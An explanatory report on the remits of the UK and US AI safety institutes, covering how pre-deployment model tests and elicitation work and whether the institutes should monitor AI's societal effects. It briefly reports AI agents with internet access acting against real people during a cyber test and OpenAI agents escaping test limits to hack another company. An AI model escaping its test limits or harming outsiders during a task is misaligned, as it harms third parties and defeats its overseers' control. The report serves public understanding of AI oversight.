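# Whether AI Safety Institutes Should Monitor AI's Effects on Society

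## What AI safety institutes do, and what counts as an effect on society

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments followed. The institutes mainly try to find out what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, or whether it could act in ways its operators cannot control. AI also has effects that no test of a single model would reveal, such as changes in how many people have work or in how voters form their opinions. AI policy researchers disagree about whether the institutes should monitor these effects too.

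### Where the institutes came from

The British institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, a team the government announced in April 2023 to focus its work on the most advanced models. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), which also covers this history, Britain put in around £100 million and hired dozens of researchers, while the US institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Japan set up a third institute in February 2024. The British and US institutes have both since changed their names, the British one to the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (UK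 AISI for short, under either name).

Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave and found that all were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory power. Safety testing was central to their work. None had "catch-all" responsibility for AI in its country, which Araujo and colleagues considered an advantage. They reasoned that ministries already responsible for areas such as health or schools can deal with AI there, while the most advanced models change so fast that government needs a dedicated body to keep up. A small expert team with no budgets or benefits to hand out also avoids much procedure and political friction. The European Union's AI Office, which started in early 2024, both tests models and regulates the whole AI market. Critics were already complaining in 2024 that the institutes specialized too much and neglected matters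 such as fairness and bias.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body the mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, still describes the institute's primary role as testing new models before and after release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organizations in ten other countries.

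### How a pre-deployment test works

A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. Pre-deployment testing is model evaluation done before the developer releases the model. Two well-documented cases are the joint US and British test of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 and UK AISI's test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Developers have to give an institute access to their models, and in Britain they do so voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI has no legal power to compel anyone. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because it feared what the model could do to computer networks. UK AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But in September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic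 could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute might not get the two companies' next models.

The kind of access also matters, because a tester who sees only the public version of a model cannot easily tell whether it lacks a dangerous skill or has the skill but refuses to use it. In the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, staff asked for both the public version and a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. They also asked to be able to switch off safeguards and train the model further.

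**Choosing a risk.** Staff pick a harm, map how a model might contribute to it, and base the test on that path. If they are worried about an inexperienced criminal, the prompts should read like ones such a person would write. For o1, the two institutes chose biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. Because the developer may allow only a short time for testing, UK AISI designs its tests and drafts the report's format before it gets access to the model.

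The simplest tests of a model are sets of questions. Others give the model software tools and let it work through many steps alone, and a model used this way is called an agent. A common format is "capture the flag", in which the agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In 2024 the AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing, which it called a work in progress. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If the results show a worrying jump, staff spend another week or two on manual tests. For the most serious cases, experts probe the model for several weeks, which can include studies in which people attempt a task with and without AI.

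The tasks have since grown. One task for Mythos was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which UK AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The tests have also become more dangerous to run. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that agents with internet access had acted against real people during a cyber test. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

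Testers try to draw out a model's full ability, which they call elicitation, because otherwise they might judge a dangerous model harmless. A skilled user can often get much more out of a model than a plain question does, so staff improve the prompts, supply tools, or have the model produce several answers and keep the best. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

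US AISI and UK AISI (2024) followed this routine when they tested o1. The early version of the model had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes first ran a practice set of tasks, read through the results and adjusted the prompts and environments. They then ran the full set, found remaining faults, went back to the practice tasks to reduce them, and ran everything again.

A computer can score capture-the-flag tasks, since the agent either submits the flag or doesn't. For open-ended answers, UK AISI uses human experts or a second model with a marking scheme that experts wrote. Models' results vary between attempts, so testers repeat each task. The US institute gave o1 forty public hacking challenges, ten times each. On average, 35% of single attempts succeeded (Pass@1), and o1 solved 45% of the challenges at least once in ten attempts (Pass@10). The best comparison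 model scored 30% on Pass@1 and 35% on Pass@10. Pass@10 is the more relevant measure for an attacker who can see immediately whether a break-in worked and can easily try again.

US AISI and UK AISI calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation across tasks by the square root of one less than the number of tasks. With just forty tasks, that comes to about eight percentage points for each Pass@10 figure here, so o1's ten-point lead is only suggestive.

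**Report.** The two institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before o1's release. Developers use such findings to strengthen safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The British founding paper also promised results to policymakers and regulators. The public reports state the limits of their results. The o1 report warns that its results do not show that the model is safe or fit for release. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, but the practice network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended system. A newer version of Mythos later scored higher in the institute's tests, so the original result applies only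 to the version tested.

### Three levels of question

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three layers by what the investigator examines: the capability of the system, its interaction with people, and its impact on larger systems such as the economy. This distinction helps show which questions a test can and cannot answer. The paper's worked example is misinformation, but the same layers apply to persuasion, which often comes up in arguments about the institutes.

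Whether a model can persuade people is a question about its capability. A tester could test this before release by having the model argue for a higher fuel tax in several hundred ways and asking graders to compare the results with arguments by human writers. But a grader's opinion that an argument is strong is weak evidence that it would change anyone's mind.

Testing whether a model changes the minds of people who talk to it requires human participants. Experimenters could ask a few thousand volunteers what they think of the fuel tax, then randomly assign half to discuss it with the model and half to chat with the model about something else. They would then ask everyone again, and the difference between the two groups would be the effect of discussing the tax with the model. This is a human study, meaning an experiment or survey that measures what happens to people who use AI, rather than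 what the model can do. Weidinger and colleagues note that some effects on users appear only after long or frequent use. To measure those effects, researchers have to follow the same people over time. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) already runs some human studies. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists large persuasion experiments and a study of whether chatbots misinform voters, among a much greater number of model tests.

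Polls alone can't show whether chatbots are shifting public opinion. If support for the fuel tax fell by four points in a year, the cause might be chatbots or the price of fuel. Nor can investigators simply scale up the experiment. Suppose a conversation moves opinion by five points on a hundred-point scale, and 2% of adults have one. Average opinion then moves by a tenth of a point, which no ordinary poll would detect, and by less if the effect fades or other chatbots argue the opposite. The real effect could also be larger, because people repeat what they have heard and campaigns adapt to it. An investigator would need to know who uses which systems and for what. They would also need to use opinion as an indicator, a quantity that someone measures repeatedly to see whether a condition is getting better or worse. Finally, they would need a comparison group that AI had not reached, which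 becomes hard to find once most people use AI or know someone who does.

A society-wide effect is a change in a population, market or institution that arises from many uses of AI and that nobody can detect by examining a single model. The boundaries between the levels are gradual, as Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge, and work on all three can go on at once. Still, the distinction helps clarify official terms. In 2023 the UK government grouped manipulation, psychological effects, and "impacts on democracy and trust in institutions" under the heading "societal impacts". An institute could therefore truthfully claim to work on societal impacts while working only at the first level. UK AISI's later term, "societal resilience", is about as loose, covering its work on risks that appear as AI is widely deployed and on ways to withstand them.

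Most published evaluations have covered only the first level, capability. Google DeepMind (2023) sorted the generative AI evaluations its researchers could find and classed 85.6% as capability, 9.1% as human interaction and 5.3% as systemic impact. That count is three years old, and the researchers did not think it was complete, but a few missed papers would not explain such a large imbalance.

Weidinger and colleagues, who all worked at Google DeepMind, give developers the main responsibility for testing capability. They think governments and other outsiders are often best placed to study systemic impact, because they may have public data and specialist knowledge and can continue the work for years. The paper does not choose between an AI safety institute and other government bodies, such as labor departments and statistical offices. In some countries, these also include technology assessment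 bodies, which advise a legislature or government on the wider consequences of new technologies.

### Four positions

The most far-reaching society-wide effect in this debate is gradual disempowerment. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI replaces the human participation all three have depended on. This could happen without any single failure or a takeover by machines.

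Some want the institutes to keep to model testing, because it is urgent and few other public bodies can do it. Others want them to track the loss of human influence across society, since it could advance even if every model passes its tests. A more modest proposal is that they add human studies of persuasion and of reliance on AI to their capability tests, and stop there. A fourth position is that society-wide effects, especially on employment, should be left to the departments that already hold the data.

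## The remits of the UK and US institutes since 2023

UK AISI already has a team whose job is to monitor how people use AI. The US center's published tasks don't include this. Both governments added and dropped tasks piecemeal, often while announcing a new name, rather than choosing among the four positions. The names don't reliably describe the institutes' work.

### What Britain planned in 2023

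In November 2023 the UK government gave its institute three core functions: evaluating AI systems, doing research and sharing information. The government made societal impacts one of four priorities for early evaluations, along with misuse, the security of AI systems and loss of control. Societal impacts included effects on users and on democracy, privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

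A tester can look for biased outputs before a model's release. The government expected to assess other impacts partly after release, using incident reports and data on how people used the systems. It suggested that the institute might help academics and the public report harms, and might collect and share usage data. One possible research project was to find ways of measuring "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects of integrating AI into society". The government said only that the institute "may" or "could" do these things, but monitoring AI's effects on society was an option from the start.

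Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that AI could change labor markets faster than any earlier technology and could put unaccountable power into a few hands, but neither concern was among the priorities for evaluation.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the institute announced grants for research on "systemic" safety, which means protecting the places where people use AI, such as hospitals, financial markets and transport, rather than improving the models. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 300 applications came in. Outside reviewers cut them to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20 projects. Each received up to £200,000 for about a year's work.

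Some of the winners study society fairly directly. One group is looking at how false AI-generated content could worsen public disorder after a security incident. Others examine how automation affects operators' skills, or train union members to recognize AI risks at work. Several are closer to engineering, such as a project at Imperial College London on keeping data confidential while a model processes it. The grants widened the range of questions the institute paid for, but judging by their titles, none of the twenty projects sets up a lasting measurement of a population that would show change over time. The nearest is a University of Nottingham project on how to investigate AI incidents and learn from them.

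### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, Donelan's Labour successor, changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, to signal a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but Kyle said in the same announcement that its work "won't change".

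Those two statements are hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which included biased outputs and discrimination among the things to evaluate. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, that his own department would deal with the excluded subjects. It would do so through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds remedies for bias, and through its work on AI assurance, which concerns the safe and responsible adoption of AI. On the same day, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That may be a fair description of how staff spent their time, since safety testing was central from the beginning, but it is wrong about the official remit.

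Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, immediately objected. He warned in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that a range of harms the government had promised to tackle might now go unaddressed, and said he could not tell whether anyone else had a plan for them.

However, Kyle excluded only bias, discrimination and freedom of speech. He neither ruled out nor promised work on employment, people's dependence on AI, or persuasion.

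### The monitoring team

In May 2025, three months after the renaming, the AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda*, which covers six areas of risk. Four were expected: cyberattacks, dangerous science, crime, and systems that act without human control. The other two were human influence and societal resilience. The agenda calls societal resilience "a new research activity for 2025".

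The Human Influence team mostly runs laboratory studies of individuals who interact with AI. It studies deliberate persuasion and deception, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence too subtle for the user to notice. It also surveys public attitudes. In one survey of more than a thousand people, most British respondents agreed that AI should disclose that it is not human and should not express emotions.

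Societal Resilience has a wider remit. Its staff planned to track how businesses, organizations and individuals use AI, using statistics from data streams as well as interviews, case studies and field observation. They would use this evidence to model how large risks develop, including overreliance on AI, markets destabilized by interactions among many AI agents, failures in critical infrastructure, and a flood of AI-generated content. They also listed threats to economic stability from changes in the labor market, so the employment question that Donelan raised in 2023 eventually entered the research program.

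The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* gives the team's task in official terms. The team is to monitor the deployment of frontier AI, the usual British name for the most advanced systems, in different settings, and to supply the government with risk assessments. It started with four priorities:

- Critical overreliance. Operators of energy grids, supply chains or telephone networks could depend on AI so heavily that its mistakes cause accidents or widespread failures.
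- Emotional dependence. AI companions and other humanlike systems could leave users, especially young ones, attached to them and easy to manipulate.
- Fraud and crime. Criminals already use AI to make scams more convincing and to run more of them.
- Financial instability. AI agents that react to one another in financial markets could make prices swing more and help cause a crash.

The team is also "interested in monitoring" the labor market, the circulation of information, and the use of AI in education, health care and the courts, but these come second to its four priorities. The institute chose the four by asking whether current or near-term AI could cause serious harm and whether the team could feasibly track and reduce that harm. Those rules are sensible for a small team, but they favor harms that produce countable events, such as frauds and outages, over slow changes in who has influence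 over what. Gradual disempowerment would have trouble getting onto such a list, however serious it was.

The planned methods go well beyond model testing. Staff intend to map which sectors and groups use AI for which tasks, including unapproved uses, and to work out who is most vulnerable. They also want to build indicators of how the risks change as AI spreads. Some of the work uses familiar skills, such as getting a model to show its full ability, but the team also scrapes web data and runs experiments on how people use AI. Outside researchers do part of the work through another grant program, the Challenge Fund.

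### Why the name narrowed as the work widened

In February 2025, ministers gave the institute a narrower name, and by May it was describing its broadest monitoring task yet. None of Kyle's statements that month mentions the new team, and the agenda does not discuss the renaming, so any explanation for the contrast is an inference.

The most likely explanation is that ministers were avoiding particular subjects rather than the study of society in general. The 2023 plan included bias and discrimination, but the new team left them out of the risks it set out to track and listed failing infrastructure, fraud and market crashes instead. A minister can defend these three as security problems without entering an argument about free speech. The team describes even emotional dependence partly as a vulnerability to manipulation.

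Another, more mundane explanation may account for much of the timing. The systemic safety grants dated from 2024, before the change of name and under a different government, so staff may have just continued toward a subject they were already funding. Either way, the institute did not limit itself to model testing after adding "security" to its name, which suggests that a name or mission statement can't be relied on to fix its remit.

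The amount of monitoring is harder to establish. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million in grants. It listed societal resilience last among seven examples of its research areas and gave no separate figure for the team. The best available indication is the systemic safety program, whose 20 grants could have totaled at most £4 million, about 6% of one year's funding.

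Splitting 100 technical staff evenly over the seven areas would give the team about fourteen people. The actual number is probably lower, because biology and criminal misuse, which are not on the list, also need staff, and the institute's main job is still testing. A team of fourteen could run or commission a few good studies, but it would struggle to track a whole country regularly without relying heavily on other people's data.

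### The move to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, to which the institute had belonged. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Specifically, the institute is now in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that combines the prime minister's staff with the core functions of the Cabinet Office. The institute's web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which its directors wrote at the end of November, still places the institute in the abolished department.

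Burnham set up an AI Taskforce in the same office. Its remit is to transform public services and increase growth, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The Taskforce directs the government's AI strategy and promotes the use of AI across the public sector. Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports to the prime minister, while the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads it and attends Cabinet. The July announcements gave the Taskforce no duty to measure harm and did not mention Societal Resilience.

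The reorganization divided the subjects that the monitoring team had hoped to follow among different departments. Online safety and disinformation went to the enlarged culture department. Tom Loosemore, a cofounder of the Government Digital Service, says in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) that the business department would oversee the adoption of AI and preparedness for it. Ball worries that Burnham has spread AI policy across so many departments that nobody can grasp the whole. A monitoring team at the center of government could therefore be useful, because it could combine evidence from departments that each see one part. But it would first have to obtain that evidence, and the July documents give it no new right to request it.

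Kyle's promise about bias also looks weaker now. He had pointed to programs in his own department, which has since been broken up. The published summary of the breakup does not mention those programs.

Since the move, ministers have talked about the institute mainly in connection with model testing and dangerous incidents. In September Jade Leung, who had helped to build the institute, became its vice-chair and also security adviser to the Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Her two roles linked the bodies but gave them no shared monitoring duty. In October, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the institute was evaluating the latest models and working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how the country should respond to incidents involving AI agents.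 Narayan called for a "whole-society approach to resilience", but the measures he announced concerned cyber defense and emergencies, a much narrower range than what the institute meant by societal resilience in 2025.

In late November the institute again warned publicly about the models. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports its view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The institute still has its monitoring task, but the warning suggests that the prime minister's office will focus on the models.

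The institute's powers have not changed since 2023, and it relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily. In September, Onwurah asked Narayan whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits and hacked another company, or whether the government was considering legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The October announcement included a promise to look at the reporting of near misses and at stronger cyber legislation. Such rules would provide more information about accidents but little about ordinary use.

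### The US center, 2024 and 2025

The American institute had a narrower job from early on. Under President Biden it served as a kind of testing ground for new models and worked with companies on evaluation and standards, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In November 2024 it formed a taskforce on the national security risks of AI. NIST lists the first members as experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. That is a sensible group for judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but it did not include the Labor Department. The taskforce continued after the institute was renamed and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

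In early 2025, under President Trump, the institute narrowly escaped deep cuts and was left out of the AI summit in Paris. Axios reported in late May that it would be renamed the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, but on June 3 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced a name without "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Lutnick presented this as a break with the past, but the practical change was smaller. In a statement that MeriTalk quoted, he complained that national security had long served as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the center would stay in NIST and keep evaluating safety and vulnerabilities, while paying more attention to the potential of commercial AI. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group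 Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuation of the "core mission under a new name" in a statement that MacKenzie published.

Carson's reading fits the center's tasks better than Lutnick's rhetoric does. The center became the government's main contact for companies that want their systems tested. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House also asked the center to evaluate advanced models for national security risks and to check Chinese models for Communist Party censorship and talking points. It left the study of AI's effects on jobs to the Labor Department and the statistical agencies.

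### The House bill of June 2026

Lutnick set up CAISI by his own decision, and a later secretary could presumably undo it the same way. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated June 22, would give such a center a basis in law by requiring the commerce secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST within 60 days. The drafters evidently had the existing center in mind, since the initials are the same and one clerical line of the draft still has "Standards" instead of "Security".

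The draft would authorize $20 million a year, twice what the US institute had early on but well below the British budget. The center could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules on appointments and pay. Its director would evaluate American and foreign systems, work on defenses against tampering and data leaks, support voluntary standards, and compare AI development in the United States with that of its adversaries. The director would have no power to regulate or enforce, and could not publish a company's information without its consent. The law would expire after five years.

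No clause in the draft mentions employment, public opinion or dependence on AI. The closest provision is the center's first activity, which is to measure risks related to AI systems, "including national security risks and economic security risks". The draft does not define economic security, so a director who wanted to study mass unemployment could argue that it qualifies, and that "including" allows for other risks. A catch-all clause also permits any further action the director finds necessary to carry out the center's activities.

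The rest of the draft makes that reading hard to support. Its examples of security risks are cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The director would have to consult the White House science office, the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. The Labor Department could join only if the director judged it relevant. The yearly report to Congress would cover new capabilities and international competition, with no section on how Americans use AI or how that use affects them. A future director might cite the loose wording to justify a small study, but it would be weak support for a monitoring program, especially one that annoyed the companies whose voluntary cooperation the center depends on.

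### From CAISI to CAISSI

The latest change of name came from an order that Trump signed on September 29, 2026, and has little to do with the center itself. The order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of a new era. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. NIST updated its general web page on AI, which dates from 2017, the day after the order, and the page is now titled *Super intelligence*.

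By November 24 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST gives no reason for the change, but it was almost certainly the order. Compliance with the order has been patchy. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found in December that some agencies still wrote "AI", and the center's page still has a news item under the old initials.

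The mission seems unchanged. The Commerce Department's June 2025 task list, which the nonprofit SSTI reproduced, starts with guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, followed by voluntary agreements with developers. The list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* starts with the same tasks in nearly the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI".

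Under the current list, the center is to concentrate its evaluations on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That wording would make a wider role difficult, because testers can demonstrate that a model finds a software flaw but not that AI will weaken voters' control over their government over twenty years, even if it will.

Two of the center's other tasks do concern society. It assesses the adoption of foreign AI systems, and it looks for "malign foreign influence" that might arise from the use of adversaries' systems. To assess adoption properly, its staff need to know who uses Chinese models and for what. The British team wants the same kind of information about all models, whereas the center is concerned with security and international competition. If Congress or a later administration wanted the center to follow Americans' use of AI more generally,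 its work on foreign adoption would be the easiest place to start.

### The remits in December 2026

| | UK AISI | US center (CAISSI) | Center proposed in the June 2026 House bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Government policy; part of the Cabinet Office | Decision of the commerce secretary; part of NIST | An act of Congress that expires after five years |
| Stated risks | Cyberattacks, dangerous science, crime, autonomous systems, human influence, and wide deployment of AI | "Demonstrable" national security risks, especially cyber, biological and chemical; vulnerabilities and influence from adversaries' systems | National and economic security, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
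| Society-wide tasks | Monitor deployment, with four priorities; secondary interest in jobs and information | No general task; assesses adoption of foreign systems | None by name; "economic security" might stretch to some |
| Powers | No power to compel developers; advises government | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements; no power to regulate or enforce |

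## The case for keeping institutes to model testing

The US center comes closest to practicing this position, since it concentrates on risks that its staff can demonstrate in a model. When Britain's institute changed its name in February 2025, the minister, Kyle, gave reasons for a similar focus. He wrote that danger might come from people misusing AI models or, as an international report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had warned, from the models themselves. Araujo, Fort and Guest argued in 2024 that a small expert body benefits from not being responsible for everything to do with AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want to protect UK AISI's technical staff from extra duties, though they also propose a few new ones.

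None of these people argues that institutes should only test models, and Kyle's institute announced its monitoring team three months after his letter. Their reasons still make a serious four-part case for that limit.

### Classified knowledge

Some model tests require secret information. To judge whether a model's advice would really help someone make a nerve agent, a tester needs to know at which steps attempts usually fail, and governments don't publish that. Only people with security clearance may see it, and governments decide who gets clearance. So if a government's own institute doesn't run these tests, universities and charities can't run them instead, though they could study AI's effects on jobs or public opinion.

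The institutes and their governments withhold a good deal of information. The AI Security Institute says it cannot publish its full methods and research aims because its work is sensitive. In August 2026, *AISN #79*, a newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reported that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but would not release it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

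However, some people outside the civil service also have clearance. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to help agencies test models. These centers already work with the agencies concerned, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. If that arrangement is workable, the government has to control the secret tests but doesn't have to employ everyone who runs them.

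Much testing also requires no secret information. The US institute, for example, measured o1's hacking ability with forty public challenges. The argument from secrecy therefore shows that the institutes must do the classified part of the work, but not that they should do nothing else. It does give a reason to keep social research elsewhere, because other researchers need to be able to check a survey or an experiment. Secrecy makes such research harder but not impossible, since UK AISI has published large persuasion studies.

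### Scarce staff

In June 2023 the British science department employed one AI researcher. Less than a year later, the AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and it now has more than 100 technical staff. Companies pay such people more than the government does, so ministers can't easily hire another hundred. If few people can test the most advanced models, any other work they take on reduces the number of tests they can run.

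If an institute moved fourteen testers to monitoring society, it could run roughly thirty fewer thorough tests a year. This estimate assumes that a test takes five people four weeks, or 20 person-weeks, which is the upper end of what the automated and manual stages together took in 2024. Fourteen testers working 45 weeks a year provide 630 person-weeks.

That figure is an upper limit because it assumes that everyone on the monitoring team could otherwise test models, which a survey statistician or a labor economist probably couldn't. Hiring such people separately would use money and managers' time but wouldn't take testers away from their work. The staffing argument is therefore strongest against the additions closest to testing, such as experiments in which a tester has to get a model to perform as well as it can before volunteers use it.

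Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept the shortage but still want the institute to do more than test models before release. They call its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. They don't want it to become a research funder, which to some extent it already is, or to lead the use of AI in public services. Their main proposal is that it help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems. The institute would develop Inspect, its free testing software, into a common standard and help set requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify those firms. They admit that this goes beyond the institute's current remit and would need a political decision. They also want the institute to take on neglected technical research, such as ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do.

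One practical argument for branching out is that UK AISI can no longer count on seeing models early. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. UK AISI regained access after 17 days. If the break had lasted, an institute that only tested models would have had little to do.

Both of these proposals use skills that testers already have, and neither involves monitoring AI's effects on society. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should work where it can add something unique. By that standard, counting jobs would be a poor use of the institute, because statistical offices already do it. The case for mapping how people use the most advanced models is stronger, since testers know better than most what those models can do.

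### Risks that staff can demonstrate

An institute without legal powers has to persuade ministers and companies, who can more easily ignore a finding when the evidence is disputable. A demonstration that one model can do something dangerous is harder to dispute than a claim about the condition of a whole society. An institute that keeps to severe, demonstrable risks should therefore find its work and budget easier to defend. The argument is stronger if governments are also quicker to abolish broad bodies than narrow ones.

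British experience gives some support to keeping institutes to model testing. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government praised the institute for "putting hard numbers" behind a discussion often driven by speculation. In April 2026 the institute found that Mythos was much better at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before. That month two ministers sent business leaders an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), warning that new models were becoming able to do work that had once required rare expertise. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, presented the letter and the test result together in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Whether the test prompted the letter or only supported it, companies received a specific warning while they could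 still act on it. A finding about voters' declining influence seems unlikely to lead to a letter that quickly.

UK AISI's published criteria favor risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially risks that the most advanced capabilities make worse. Those criteria alone would not exclude society-wide effects, since mass unemployment would be severe and widespread. The US center's requirement that a risk be "demonstrable" does exclude most of them.

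The main difficulty with limiting institutes to model testing is that an institute could pass every model and still miss a harm that arises from their combined use. Suppose ten employers each reject 70% of applicants. If their recruiters decide independently, and an applicant has a 70% chance of rejection from each, the chance of being rejected by all ten is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. If all ten employers instead use the same AI model, which also rejects 70% of applicants and always gives the same answer about the same person, that chance rises to 70%. A tester who compared the model with a human recruiter would find the same rejection rate, and perhaps better judgment. No test of the model would reveal the harm, because it comes from ten employers relying on the same model.

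Someone who favors a narrow remit can reply that other bodies can monitor AI's effects on society. A labor department could survey job seekers and notice that some kept failing to find work, without knowing much about AI. This is a good argument where a department has both the duty and the data. It is weaker for changes that span several departments, such as growing dependence on AI in schools, offices and government at the same time.

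The case for a narrow remit also fails if no other body monitors AI's effects on society. That may now be true of bias, since the department that Kyle said would handle it no longer exists. Ministers who wanted to narrow UK AISI's remit today would have to close or move its monitoring team, so they would need to name the body that takes over its work.

### Urgency and the letter of November 2026

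The remaining argument is that testing is more urgent. Dangerous abilities are growing quickly, and testers need to find them before the models spread. Slower social changes, on this view, can still be studied in a few years. An institute with a little more money or time should therefore spend it on testing.

UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, gave the first of those premises strong support in a letter to Burnham dated November 29, 2026. They were most concerned that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement. They wrote, as quoted by The Straits Times, that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months".

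*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of the figures behind this judgment. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting pay in shares.

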